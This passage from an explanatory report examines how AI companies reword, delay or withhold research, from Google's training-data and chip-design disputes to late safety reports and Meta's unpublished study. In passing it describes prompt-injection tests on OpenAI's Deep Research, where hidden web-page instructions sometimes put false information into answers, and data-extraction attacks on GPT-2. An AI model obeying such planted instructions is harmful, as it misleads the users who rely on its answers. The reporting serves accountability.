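Two blog posts about the paper from that winter show the gap. Carlini (2020) wrote *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* for Google's blog, using the lawyers' preferred word, "considerations", in the title. He presented the leaks as a privacy risk and mentioned neither copyright nor any law. Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), four co-authors from outside Google, wrote more freely in *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* They asked whether memorized personal data violates European privacy law, and whether a company must retrain a model when someone demands deletion. They reported that GPT-3, a larger model, had reproduced about 240 words of a Harry Potter novel before making a mistake. They also thought their results weakened the argument,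 which OpenAI and others had made to the US Patent Office, that such models hardly ever copy their training text.

The posts agree on the main result but respond to it differently. Carlini recommended differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits what a model can reveal about any single training example, and pointed to Google's own software for it. His co-authors wrote that it "probably won't save the day". Carlini also mentioned the technique's limits, so the posts did not contradict each other, but someone who read only Google's post would have come away more reassured.

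### The dispute over "Stochastic Parrots"

Google's most famous dispute was over withdrawing a paper, not rewording it. Timnit Gebru wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's AI ethics team with her, and several others. The draft covered four risks of large language models, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). One was environmental, and the draft cited an estimate that a particularly intensive training method would emit the equivalent of 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide. Another was racial bias, which Fortune (2020) pointed out was awkward for Google because its search engine used such a model. VentureBeat, which obtained a copy, reported that the authors also asked whether a language model can be too big.

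Vice reported that Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October 2020 and had approval a day later. The AI Whistleblower Initiative says her manager had approved it. In November, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, ordered that it be retracted, although the authors had until the end of January to make changes, according to The Verge (2020). Gebru replied that she would not retract it without further discussion, and that she would resign after a suitable period if Google refused. Data Center Dynamics reported that Google immediately accepted her resignation and cut off her accounts, but Gebru says Google fired her. Nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter supporting her.

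Jeff Dean told staff that the paper had fallen below Google's standard for publication. In his email, which Platformer published, he said it ignored research that included later work showing that large models could run much more efficiently, and recent work on reducing bias. At a staff meeting in February 2021 he added that it was a problem to cite data "off by close to a factor of a hundred", probably meaning the carbon estimate. Gebru replied that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the same source, but a widely cited number can still be wrong. If Dean was right, the true figure was nearer 6,000 pounds, and any good reviewer would have asked for a correction. But the authors could have corrected it in a sentence, and they had two months left. Dean's criticisms justify revising the paper but only weakly support withdrawing it.

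Mitchell told Reuters that if Google stopped its researchers from publishing for reasons unrelated to good peer review, it was "getting into a serious problem of censorship". Google dismissed her in February 2021 for moving electronic files outside the company. She said she did so to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. These accounts could both be true, and neither shows whether the paper was sound. By then, a version of the paper was online that listed no Google affiliation and named "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as an author. Mitchell said through an attorney that Google had ordered her name removed. Because the paper came out anyway, readers can compare Dean's criticisms with its list of references.

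In a recording of the same February meeting, Dean conceded that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani told staff they needed to be comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research. Google's research executives promised that by the end of June a questionnaire would help scientists assess a project's risks, and most papers would need no extra vetting. Samy Bengio, who had overseen the ethics group, resigned in April, as Grant, Eidelson and Bass reported in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (2021).

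Carlini was dissatisfied with Google's publication process even after these promises. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained that he was leaving Google DeepMind because getting papers approved had become much harder over several years. DeepMind tightened its publication rules around the time he left. He had managed to publish only by forcing his papers through, whatever the rules were. He wrote that scientific papers should contain neither the "puff" of a press release nor the hedging of a legal brief. He gave no examples and was moving to Anthropic, a competitor, but he had made much the same complaint in 2021, when he still worked for Google and had more to lose.

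### How to look for rewording

Most readers will never see an internal email. They can still make several checks on what is public.

Comparing versions of a paper can show what was reworded. Many AI papers first appear as preprints, which authors post online before a journal or conference publishes them. Preprint servers usually keep every version with its date, and copies elsewhere can help too. A later version can be closer than an earlier one to what the authors first wrote. In January 2021, the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced the abstract of the paper on leaked training data in *Extracting Personal Information from Large Language Models Like GPT-2* (Schneier, 2021). In his copy, the sentence about larger models begins "For example". In the June 2021 version, it begins "Worryingly". That version also contains the word "sensitive" and a reference to Gmail's autocomplete feature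 as a model trained on private messages. In his email, Carlini gave "worrying" as an example of a word that a Google lawyer would make authors change, so the authors may have been restoring their own wording, though nobody has reported that lawyers touched this sentence.

A second pair of versions is harder to interpret. In *SoK*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues argued in 2022 that large models may be impossible to secure. In May 2023 they changed "security" to "safety" in the title, and the paper, renamed *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, now ends with a call for a moratorium on rushed deployment. Bjarnason (2023), in a note with the same title, wrote that the authors had "apparently" had to tone down the first version while they worked for Google. But a passage quoted in *Google Bard is a glorious reinvention of black-hat SEO spam and keyword-stuffing* mentions only one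 author who worked for Google, and most of the authors list a Swiss university as their employer. ChatGPT had also come out between the two versions, which gave them another reason to sound more alarmed. Comparing versions of a paper can't establish who wanted a change.

The next step is to read the tables before the abstract. People who soften a paper's prose usually leave the numbers intact, because changing them would be fraud. It helps to summarize the main table in one sentence and compare that with the abstract. The Persian paper is a mild example of a mismatch, because its abstract omits how often Google Translate needed correcting. The omission is fair, since the study tested how well software understands Persian and used Google Translate only as a tool. A mismatch matters when the missing result answers the paper's main question.

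Readers can then look for products and comparisons that they would expect to find but that are missing. A survey of large recommendation systems that omits YouTube should puzzle even a reader who hasn't heard of the Reuters story. The training-data paper also has a gap, because it reports experiments on OpenAI's GPT-2 and not on a Google model. The paper's explanation is that GPT-2 and its training data were already public, so the attack would do little harm. That is a good reason, but readers still have no measurement of how much Google's models leaked.

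Footnotes, acknowledgments and author lists can also record a dispute. Reuters could not find out why the recommendation paper did not credit Google researchers. In the July 2021 version, a footnote to two of the names says earlier versions withheld them "by determination of their employer". The Persian paper carries a note that the authors' views are not those of the company they work for. Many employers want such a disclaimer, so it does not prove a dispute by itself.

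Finally, a reader can ask the authors, starting with any who work outside Google, since they are less likely to need permission to answer. A question such as "Did anyone outside the research team ask you to remove a result?" is harder to deflect than a question about censorship. A failure to reply means little, as Carlini did not answer Reuters' questions about his own email.

### Edits that leave no trace

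These checks will miss most rewording, because companies usually edit a paper before anyone outside can see it. The 100 emails about the training-data paper came before its publication, and without leaks the first public version would have looked as if its authors had chosen the words freely. Two matching public versions are therefore only weak evidence that the company left the text alone. No one knows how common such edits were at Google, either. Reuters found three papers among that year's 1,000 or more projects, but it could only report the ones its sources knew about.

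The checks will also find many changes that improved a paper. Colleagues, journal referees and even lawyers sometimes catch scientists overstating their results. "Risks" may be a more accurate word than "dangers" for harm that has not happened yet. A change improves a paper if the new sentence fits the evidence better than the old one did, as when it corrects a carbon estimate that was a hundred times too high. Deleting a true finding about copyrighted text would not meet that test.

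When several changes are known, it also helps to count how many favor the company, because honest corrections should sometimes make its products look worse. Every change on Carlini's list favored Google, but he was listing the ones he objected to.

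## Telling commercial secrecy from protection of the company's image

A company that withholds a paper can usually give a respectable reason, which is sometimes the real one. Google stated in writing that one purpose of its "sensitive topics" review was to protect its reputation, but few companies admit this so openly. Outsiders generally have to infer the reason from which papers a company withholds and what it releases in the meantime.

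Commercial secrecy and image protection can both be about money, since a bad reputation reduces sales. They differ in who would benefit if the research were published. A paper on a new training method can help competitors, while one showing that a product fails would mostly help its customers and regulators.

### Seven reasons and what each predicts

Each reason, if it is the real one, should leave its own pattern.

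| Reason | Papers it should stop | For how long | Would a trimmed version appear? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Methods a competitor could copy, whether the results are good or bad | Until competitors catch up | Yes, without the recipe | The company stops a paper that contains only test scores |
| Security flaw not yet fixed | Descriptions of a working attack | Until the fix, or a set deadline | Yes, often a short notice at once | The fix is out and the company still refuses |
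| Dangerous technical detail | Instructions for weapons, or attacks that nobody can fix quickly | Perhaps for good | Yes, the finding without the instructions | The details are already public, or the company withholds the finding too |
| User privacy | Papers that quote or identify users | Until the authors remove the personal data | Yes, with totals only | The company stops a paper that contains only totals |
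| Poor quality | Weak papers, welcome and unwelcome alike | Until the authors correct them | Yes, a corrected paper | Favorable papers with the same faults get through |
| Legal exposure | Findings that a plaintiff or regulator could use | Until the legal risk passes | Sometimes | The company also stops embarrassing results that have no legal consequences |
| Image | Unfavorable results, whatever the method | Until the result is stale or leaks | Yes, with softer wording or without the bad result | The company promptly publishes unfavorable results that nobody forced it to reveal |

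Trade secrets are fairly easy to test for. A paper on training a model more cheaply may be worth a great deal to a competitor, but one on how often the finished model makes mistakes is usually worth little, because the competitor can buy access to the model and count them. Exceptions include cases where the mistakes reveal what was in the training data.

Readers can compare how a company handles security flaws with an accepted practice. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, explain that computer security has largely settled on a compromise in which researchers publish a flaw after an embargo that leaves time for a fix. Some institutions, including Google's Project Zero, set strict deadlines. A company that keeps postponing publication without setting a date is not following this practice.

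Poor quality is harder to check as a reason for withholding research, because outsiders rarely see the rejected papers. They can instead look at the favorable research the company published. OpenAI published pilot participants' own estimates of how much time AI had saved them. A company that accepts such evidence can't easily say it stopped an unfavorable survey for being too weak.

Legal risk is the hardest reason for withholding research to separate from concern for the company's image, because many unfavorable results create both problems. If a study finds that a chatbot harms teenagers, both plaintiffs and newspapers can quote it. The motive is easier to identify when a result is only embarrassing. Scoring below a competitor breaks no law, so lawyers should have little reason to object to a paper that reports it.

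### DeepMind's rules of 2025

The Financial Times's April 2025 report on Google DeepMind is a good case for practicing with the table, because the seven current and former scientists described several kinds of restriction.

The six-month embargo fits a competitive motive best. It applies to papers on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, that the company considers "strategic", according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. It selects papers by subject and has an end date, as a rule to protect trade secrets should. Google also has reason to regret its former openness. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most of today's chatbots, but the company was late to profit from it, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. One current DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times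 that they could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer paper now. The competitive explanation would be weaker if managers waived the embargo for papers that flattered Google, but it is not publicly known whether they do.

Researchers also needed several approvals before publishing, which fits either motive. One approver may look for trade secrets and another for anything that could embarrass the company, and the researcher may never learn which of them objected.

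*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* cites three former scientists who said DeepMind was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or that showed Gemini, Google's main AI model, as weaker than models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Not wanting to help competitors is ordinary commercial secrecy, but reluctance to reveal Gemini's weaknesses looks much more like image protection, because OpenAI could run the same comparison itself. Holding back a paper could serve both purposes if the paper traced the weakness to how Google trained the model.

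Summaries differ on how firmly DeepMind enforced this. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that researchers may not publish such comparisons at all, while joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, a post on a personal blog, mentions a particular comparison of Gemini with GPT-4 that DeepMind blocked. These accounts all retell the same newspaper article, so they don't confirm one another.

DeepMind also reportedly blocked a paper on a vulnerability in ChatGPT. According to ITdaily, it feared appearing "hostile". That is a concern about image, but trade secrecy and a wish to protect Gemini don't explain the decision, since the paper would have embarrassed only OpenAI. DeepMind may also have feared that OpenAI would respond by publishing flaws in DeepMind's products. DeepMind's response, reported by joshuaberkowitz.us, was that it publishes research on security flaws under a responsible disclosure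 policy, which gives the affected company a chance to fix them first. Both accounts could be true if the paper was still waiting for OpenAI's fix. If OpenAI had already fixed the flaw and DeepMind still refused to publish, the policy would not explain the refusal.

If DeepMind held back papers on weaknesses in both Gemini and ChatGPT, its publications would make chatbots in general look better than they are, and a reader couldn't correct for that by trusting Gemini less and ChatGPT more.

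DeepMind told the newspaper that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing its strategic and competitive interests. It also acknowledged that its policy had changed, which ITdaily traces to its 2023 merger with Google Brain, another Google laboratory. DeepMind thus more or less conceded the competitive motive but did not answer the claim about Gemini's weaknesses. Later news also fits a shift toward products. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that most of the researchers who wrote the original papers on AlphaFold, DeepMind's Nobel-winning system for predicting protein shapes, had moved to other work within the previous year.

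### Safety reports that came late

Almost any of the seven reasons can delay a paper, and so can overwork. Two system cards from 2025 came out after people had begun using the products they described.

In early February OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a long report. At first it had no system card, and only subscribers who paid $200 a month could use it. *We're in Deep Research*, a commentary from that month, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had tested the model before launch, rated its risk as medium, and would publish a card when it opened the tool to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan. The commentator objected that the release wasn't very limited, since anyone could pay the $200. OpenAI published the card as promised on 25 February, the day it began the wider release described in AIwire's *OpenAI Expands Access to Deep Research*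 (2025).

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) contains several things that a company worried about its image might have left out. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as medium, higher than it had rated any earlier model's. Several tests suggested that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions on a web page, hoping the model will obey them. One such attack put false information into the model's answer in 5 of 27 attempts before OpenAI added protections and in 1 of 38 afterward. OpenAI evidently did not delay the card to hide bad news. But its first customers had used the web-browsing tool for about three weeks before they could read how a malicious page might mislead it.

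Google's delay was longer and its explanation vaguer. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, it announced that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it had favorable test results ready at release. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a brief model card in April and a fuller report only in late June.

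Google called any suggestion that it had broken its promises "inaccurate", and said it would publish a full safety report once per "model family", when the final version was ready. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, give two possible explanations from Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the think tank Center for Democracy and Technology. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have adopted a policy of holding the results until every user had the model. Either could be true without Google wanting to hide a particular finding.

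Google relied on the model's status as a preview and did not say it was protecting secrets either. The pledge it made at the 2024 summit in Seoul did let companies keep details of their safety tests private if sharing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, but they were still supposed to share those details with their home governments.

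In August, 63 British parliamentarians rejected that defense in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to DeepMind's chief executive. They argued that a company has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it, even if the company calls it "experimental". They asked DeepMind to adopt that definition, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and state who had tested each model and when. DeepMind told Fortune that it was honoring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5, but it did not say when. TIME reported that the institute had no access before the release.

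The parliamentarians have the better argument. A preview label warns users that a product may have faults, but doesn't tell them which ones.

A delay matters as much as a refusal when the people who needed a result have already acted without it. In April 2025 Google was making Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available to American college students, and a student who relied on it for a term paper that month could not have used a report published in June. Readers can judge a delay by comparing the time between a product's first public use and the report with how long the product is likely to stay current. The three-week delay for Deep Research was modest, but three months was long for Gemini because developers often replace their leading models within a year.

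An open refusal to publish can be easier to deal with than a promise that a report is "forthcoming", which leaves readers unsure whether to wait. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would publish no safety report on GPT-4.1 because this was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan point out that it also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model whose tests had shown some risks. Because OpenAI refused openly, readers knew at once that nobody had shown them whether the newer model was riskier.

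Lawmakers have since dealt with part of this problem. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers of the largest models must publish a report before or when they deploy a new one. A model counts as deployed when outsiders can use it, unless they receive it mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company might try to apply that exception to a free preview, but could hardly apply it to a $200 subscription. According to BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign a voluntary code in the European Union must send a safety report to the AI Office, the EU's regulator, before a model goes on the market, though users may not be informed by then.

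### When a company should withhold

Some safety research would help attackers if a company published all of it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave details of very few, because more than 99% had not yet been fixed. Criminals could have used a complete paper to break into computers that people were still using.

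But this left outsiders with a dramatic claim they couldn't check. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the 244-page system card contained no count or list of the flaws and no false-alarm rate.

Anthropic has since published much of the missing information on a public dashboard. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, who were known to have fixed 629. Outside security firms had examined 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic describes an individual flaw only when the time allowed for fixing it has run out. Until then it lists a hash, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the description. Nobody can work backward from the hash to the flaw, but if Anthropic later changed the description, the hash would no longer match. Withdrawn entries stay on the list with a label,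 so the company can't quietly drop a listed finding.

Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, describes finding a way to carry out a quantum attack on elliptic curve cryptography with a tenth of the resources. This encryption protects cryptocurrencies, among other things. Gidney had published similar work at Google before, but this time met resistance over whether publishing was wise. As a compromise, Google announced the resources the attack would need but kept the method secret. In March 2026 Babbush and Neven reported that a quantum computer could break the encryption in minutes with fewer than 500,000 qubits, its basic units. Earlier estimates had put the number of qubits about twenty times higher. Google also released a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that someone has a solution without seeing it. Google thus showed people who run vulnerable systems how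 urgently they had to replace them, without giving attackers instructions.

The secret lasted two months, until a French researcher, André Schrottenloher, read Google's earlier papers and worked out a method that needs similar computing resources. Meanwhile, *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) described how the security firm Trail of Bits had exploited bugs in Google's code to "prove" a better result than Google's without any scientific advance. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims. Gidney now thinks Google should simply publish such work, because announcing a secret solution draws people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. The case for withholding software flaws is stronger, since a few months may be enough to fix them.

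The best test for telling security from image protection is whether the company releases its conclusion while withholding the method, as in both of these cases. Attackers need the method, while customers and regulators can usually manage with the conclusion. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to make its chatbot give instructions for a weapon. It shouldn't publish the method, but it can announce that one exists, how often it worked and when a fix is due. If it withholds that information too, security is probably not the whole reason.

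According to Carlini, Google's lawyers did nearly the reverse with the paper on leaked training data, leaving in the method, which an attacker could use, and deleting the finding about copyrighted content. If DeepMind blocked the comparison of Gemini with GPT-4 as described, that decision also fails the test, because the conclusion would have fit in a sentence and helped no attacker. With the ChatGPT paper, DeepMind could have announced that it had found a flaw and reported it to OpenAI, then published the details later.

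The test is much less informative when the conclusion flatters the company. Anthropic's claim about thousands of flaws was also an advertisement for its model. Altman's unexplained figure for the electricity a ChatGPT query uses is another example. Such claims deserve little weight until the company provides a way to verify them, as Anthropic's dashboard partly does.

California's law nearly makes the test compulsory for the reports it covers. A developer may redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't allow redactions to protect reputation, so a company that cut a passage to protect its image would have to give a different reason in writing.

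## Comparing withheld results with published ones

The best way to check a company's reason for withholding a study is to read the study, if it becomes public. Readers can then judge whether the company's criticisms were fair and how much the published record had been missing. Few cases offer enough detail for this. The most detailed concerns an AI method that Google uses to design computer chips. Another, from Facebook, is about social media rather than AI models, but it shows how a company can drop a study after an unwelcome first result.

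### Google's chip-design paper and the unpublished rebuttal

A computer chip has large components called macros, such as memory, and many more small ones. Designers try to place the macros so that the wiring stays short and signals arrive on time. In June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that an AI system could do this in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. The system, which Google later named AlphaChip, used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. It placed the macros one at a time, received a score for the finished layout, and used that score to improve later layouts. The researchers trained it on 20 sections, or blocks, of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and reported results for five others.

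They also compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Annealing starts from a layout and makes many small changes. It usually keeps only the changes that improve the score, but sometimes accepts a worse layout so that it doesn't get stuck. AlphaChip did better than annealing in the *Nature* paper.

Another group at Google thought the paper had used a weak version of annealing. In a draft called "Stronger Baselines", they allowed annealing more kinds of change, gave it a better starting layout and ran it for the same computing time as AlphaChip. They tested both methods on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM. Annealing usually found better layouts sooner, and on the public circuits AlphaChip did about 20% worse on estimated wire length. These details come from *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024), a critique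 of the *Nature* paper. According to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), Markov had helped write the draft and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, but disclosed neither fact in the critique. The journal that published the critique has since attached a notice that it is investigating the article's content and disclosures.

Android Police's *Google fires another researcher as it confronts challenges with AI* reports that Google let the critics write a rebuttal, but an internal committee rejected it months later. Goldie and colleagues quote the committee's finding, from February 2022, that the draft rebuttal's conclusions were "not scientifically backed by the experiments". Another team had reproduced AlphaChip's results on the original data, so the committee doubted the draft's scores for AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues also say they sent the committee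 simple scripts with which AlphaChip beat even the improved annealing. If their account is right, the committee had a serious reason to demand new experiments. But it was judging criticism of a paper that Google's research chief, Jeff Dean, had co-written. Satrajit Chatterjee, who helped write the draft, alleges that Dean's subordinates chaired the committee.

Google dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022, and he sued that May. Ortiz Law Office's *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), filed on his behalf, describes him as a whistleblower who exposed fraudulent statements about the technology. A judge refused to dismiss the case, which means only that his account, if true, could amount to unlawful retaliation. Goldie and colleagues cite a sworn declaration stating that Chatterjee told a Google investigator he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it.

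Readers can judge how good AlphaChip is without deciding whether anyone committed fraud, because outsiders can test the draft's main claim. Outsiders could first read the draft on 28 March 2022, according to slides by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues. So for about nine months after the *Nature* paper came out, the public had only Google's favorable comparison.

### Testing both claims outside Google

In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published an outside test in which AlphaChip again did worse than annealing. Goldie and colleagues objected that the test had put AlphaChip at a serious disadvantage. The San Diego team had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip practices on earlier chips before starting a new one. Goldie and colleagues wrote that on one public design, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach what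 it could do in 6 hours with it. They said the team had also used less computing power, stopped training too early and relied on older chip technologies.

These objections were reasonable, although the team had an excuse for the first. In 2023 Google had not yet released a pre-trained model, and it had reported comparable results without one in its own instructions. After Google released a model in 2024, the team reran the tests, and a journal accepted the new results in December 2025. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, updated 2025) describes changes that answer most of the complaints.

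| | Google's paper | First test | Updated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | On 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released model, and the team's own attempts |
| Programs collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Chip technology (smaller is newer) | Under 7 nanometers, according to Goldie and colleagues | 45 and 12 nanometers | 45, 12 and 7 nanometers |

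The team also doubled the rounds of training. It kept to eight graphics processors because Google researchers had themselves reported good results with eight.

The updated test used three processor designs in each of three technologies, for nine comparisons in all. Annealing produced shorter wiring than Google's pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of them and a better score in six. AlphaChip did better on one measure of timing in more than half. A commercial program from the company Cadence produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in all nine. These are the results for the newest technology, with total wire length in meters:

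| Method | Ariane | BlackParrot | MemPool Group | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 1.01 | 8.88 | 27.21 | 113 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.89 | 7.27 | 26.90 | 11 hours |
| Cadence's program | 0.84 | 6.10 | 23.26 | 1 hour |
| Human experts | 1.18 | 6.52 | 24.57 | Under 12 hours |

AlphaChip's results vary from run to run, but luck is unlikely to explain the difference. On the smallest of these designs, nine runs of AlphaChip without pre-training averaged 1.01 meters of wire, with a standard deviation of 0.015. Ten runs of annealing averaged 0.90 meters and varied less. Annealing also used much less computing. On one version of BlackParrot, AlphaChip used 24 times as much.

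Goldie and colleagues also objected that commercial software released years after AlphaChip might have borrowed from it. The San Diego team therefore ran the 2019 version of Cadence's program on one design, and it still produced wiring 13% shorter than AlphaChip's.

Some of the new evidence favored Google. On the largest design, with 532 macros, AlphaChip failed without pre-training and succeeded with it, although annealing still did better. One of the critics' stronger points from 2023 also did not hold up. The first test had suggested that preliminary layouts from commercial software accounted for up to 10% of AlphaChip's performance on wire length, and the *Nature* paper had not described this step. Google's authors called the step unimportant, and the results hardly changed when the updated test left it out.

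Google also has favorable evidence that outsiders cannot inspect. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind comparison from May 2020, in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing who or what had made them. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Google did not publish the full comparison because the software licenses forbid it. According to Markov, Chatterjee's lawsuit alleges that Google got better results from commercial tools before it submitted the paper. Both claims concern unpublished tests inside Google, and at most one set can be typical.

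Google's use of AlphaChip is better documented. Its engineers adopted 10 of AlphaChip's layouts in one generation of TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. Goldie writes in a later dissertation that AlphaChip has contributed to four generations. Google would lose money by building chips from bad layouts, so AlphaChip is probably useful there. But its use doesn't show that a good version of annealing would have done worse, which was the question the draft raised.

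### Where the chip dispute stands

*Nature* added a note to the paper in September 2023 saying that its editors were investigating the performance claims. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reports that a day later the journal retracted an admiring commentary by Kahng, who had also reviewed the paper before publication and had since changed his mind. The investigation ended well for Google. According to Goldie and colleagues, an editor wrote to the authors in April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting". That September *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum in which the authors described their method in more detail.

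Critics do not agree that this settles the matter. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked Google for AlphaChip's results on public test circuits and did not get them. Cheng and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no published outside reproduction of the *Nature* claims. Other researchers have built on the idea. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first system to take this approach, but criticizes it for learning too little from each attempt.

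On public circuits, the withheld draft was closer to the truth than the published paper. Annealing, done well, usually matches or beats AlphaChip there and takes far less computation, but the 2021 *Nature* paper made it look clearly inferior. The committee may still have been right to fault the draft, since its AlphaChip experiments could have been poorly run even though better ones later supported its conclusion. In that case Google could have asked for the experiments to be redone, much as it could have asked Gebru and her co-authors to correct their carbon estimate.

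The question remains open for Google's own chips because the company has not released the TPU blocks. Google could do much to settle it without revealing any secrets by running its full method on the San Diego team's public circuits and publishing the layouts for anyone to measure.

### Meta's study of people who quit Facebook

In 2020 Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study code-named Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. According to Meta's internal documents, they "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison". American school districts, which are suing Meta and other social media companies, allege that Meta then called off further work and did not publish the findings. This account comes from a Reuters story, carried by Carrier Management (2025), about court filings that became public that November.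 An earlier version of the story, Aaj News' *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), says participants also gave up Instagram. The later version mentions only Facebook, so it is safer to cite.

The districts call the result causal evidence of harm. To support that claim, Meta's researchers would have needed to compare the people who quit with similar people who did not. The quoted sentence also gives only the direction of the difference. Readers would need to know its size, since a barely measurable improvement in mood would mean something different from a large one.

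Meta spokesperson Andy Stone, quoted by Legal Reader, described Project Mercury as a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome "expectation effects". People know when they have given up Facebook, so those who already believe it makes them unhappy may report feeling better simply because they expect to. Stone said the pilot did not solve this problem, "and that is the reason this study did not continue".

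This problem makes the pilot weak evidence, but it is a less convincing reason for publishing nothing. Meta could have released the result with a warning about expectations, or reported whether people who had no prior complaint about Facebook also felt better. If they did, expectations would be a poor explanation. Meta and its academic partners published an experiment from the 2020 election in which people left its platforms, so the company did not regard such studies as worthless. But expectations probably affect people's reported mood more than their votes.

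The districts also allege that Meta told Congress it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, despite its own research, according to Information for Practice's *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*. Meta could have had this research and still been unable to quantify the harm, since a one-week pilot would not have done so unless enough teenage girls took part. Even so, members of Congress would surely have wanted to know that a pilot existed and that its first result was unfavorable.

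If Meta had published the pilot in 2020, careful readers would have had a reason to ask for a larger study, but not a reliable estimate of how much harm Facebook does. The public record therefore lacked a warning, and nobody can tell from the pilot whether a better study would have confirmed it.

In September 2025, Congress heard testimony on allegations that lawyers had steered Meta's researchers away from gathering data on children in their work on virtual-reality headsets. This case offers even less to compare, because if the allegations are true, there may be no result for a court to recover.

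### Which withheld studies come to light

Both cases became public through lawsuits. Chatterjee sued after he lost his job, and the school districts obtained Meta's documents through their suit. Google's deleted finding about copyrighted text became public partly because some of the paper's authors worked elsewhere and could write their own blog post. A withheld study is much less likely to become public if nobody resigned over it, no plaintiff could use it and all its authors still work for the company.

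Outside experts can be reluctant to help as well. Communications of the ACM (2023) reported that some specialists would not speak openly about the chip-design dispute because Google has so much influence over academic computer scientists' research resources. Kahng was an eminent professor with a team that could spend years on the problem, but a similar dispute in a smaller field might never get an outside test.

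The studies that surface are therefore a poor guide to those that don't. In an invented example, a company withholds 100 studies, of which 10 contain alarming results and 90 are dull, unfinished or wrong. If half of the alarming ones leak but only one of the others does, the public will see six withheld studies, five of them alarming. Readers who generalize from those six will think most of the withheld studies are alarming, though only one in ten is.

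The bias could also run the other way, and the worst findings might be the least likely to surface. Companies have the most reason to protect their most damaging results, and staff may avoid writing documents that they know could end up in court. Researchers have been able to compare published drug trials with regulators' much fuller records, but AI companies are not generally required to give anyone a complete list of their internal studies.

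Quotations in lawsuits are selective too. Plaintiffs read thousands of pages and quote the lines that help them most, as a company's press office would. A reader who has only the quotations should look for the full document among the court's exhibits and check its sample size, comparison group and stated limitations before citing it. In the chip dispute, both sides quote sworn declarations from the same lawsuit, and each selects passages that make the other look worse.

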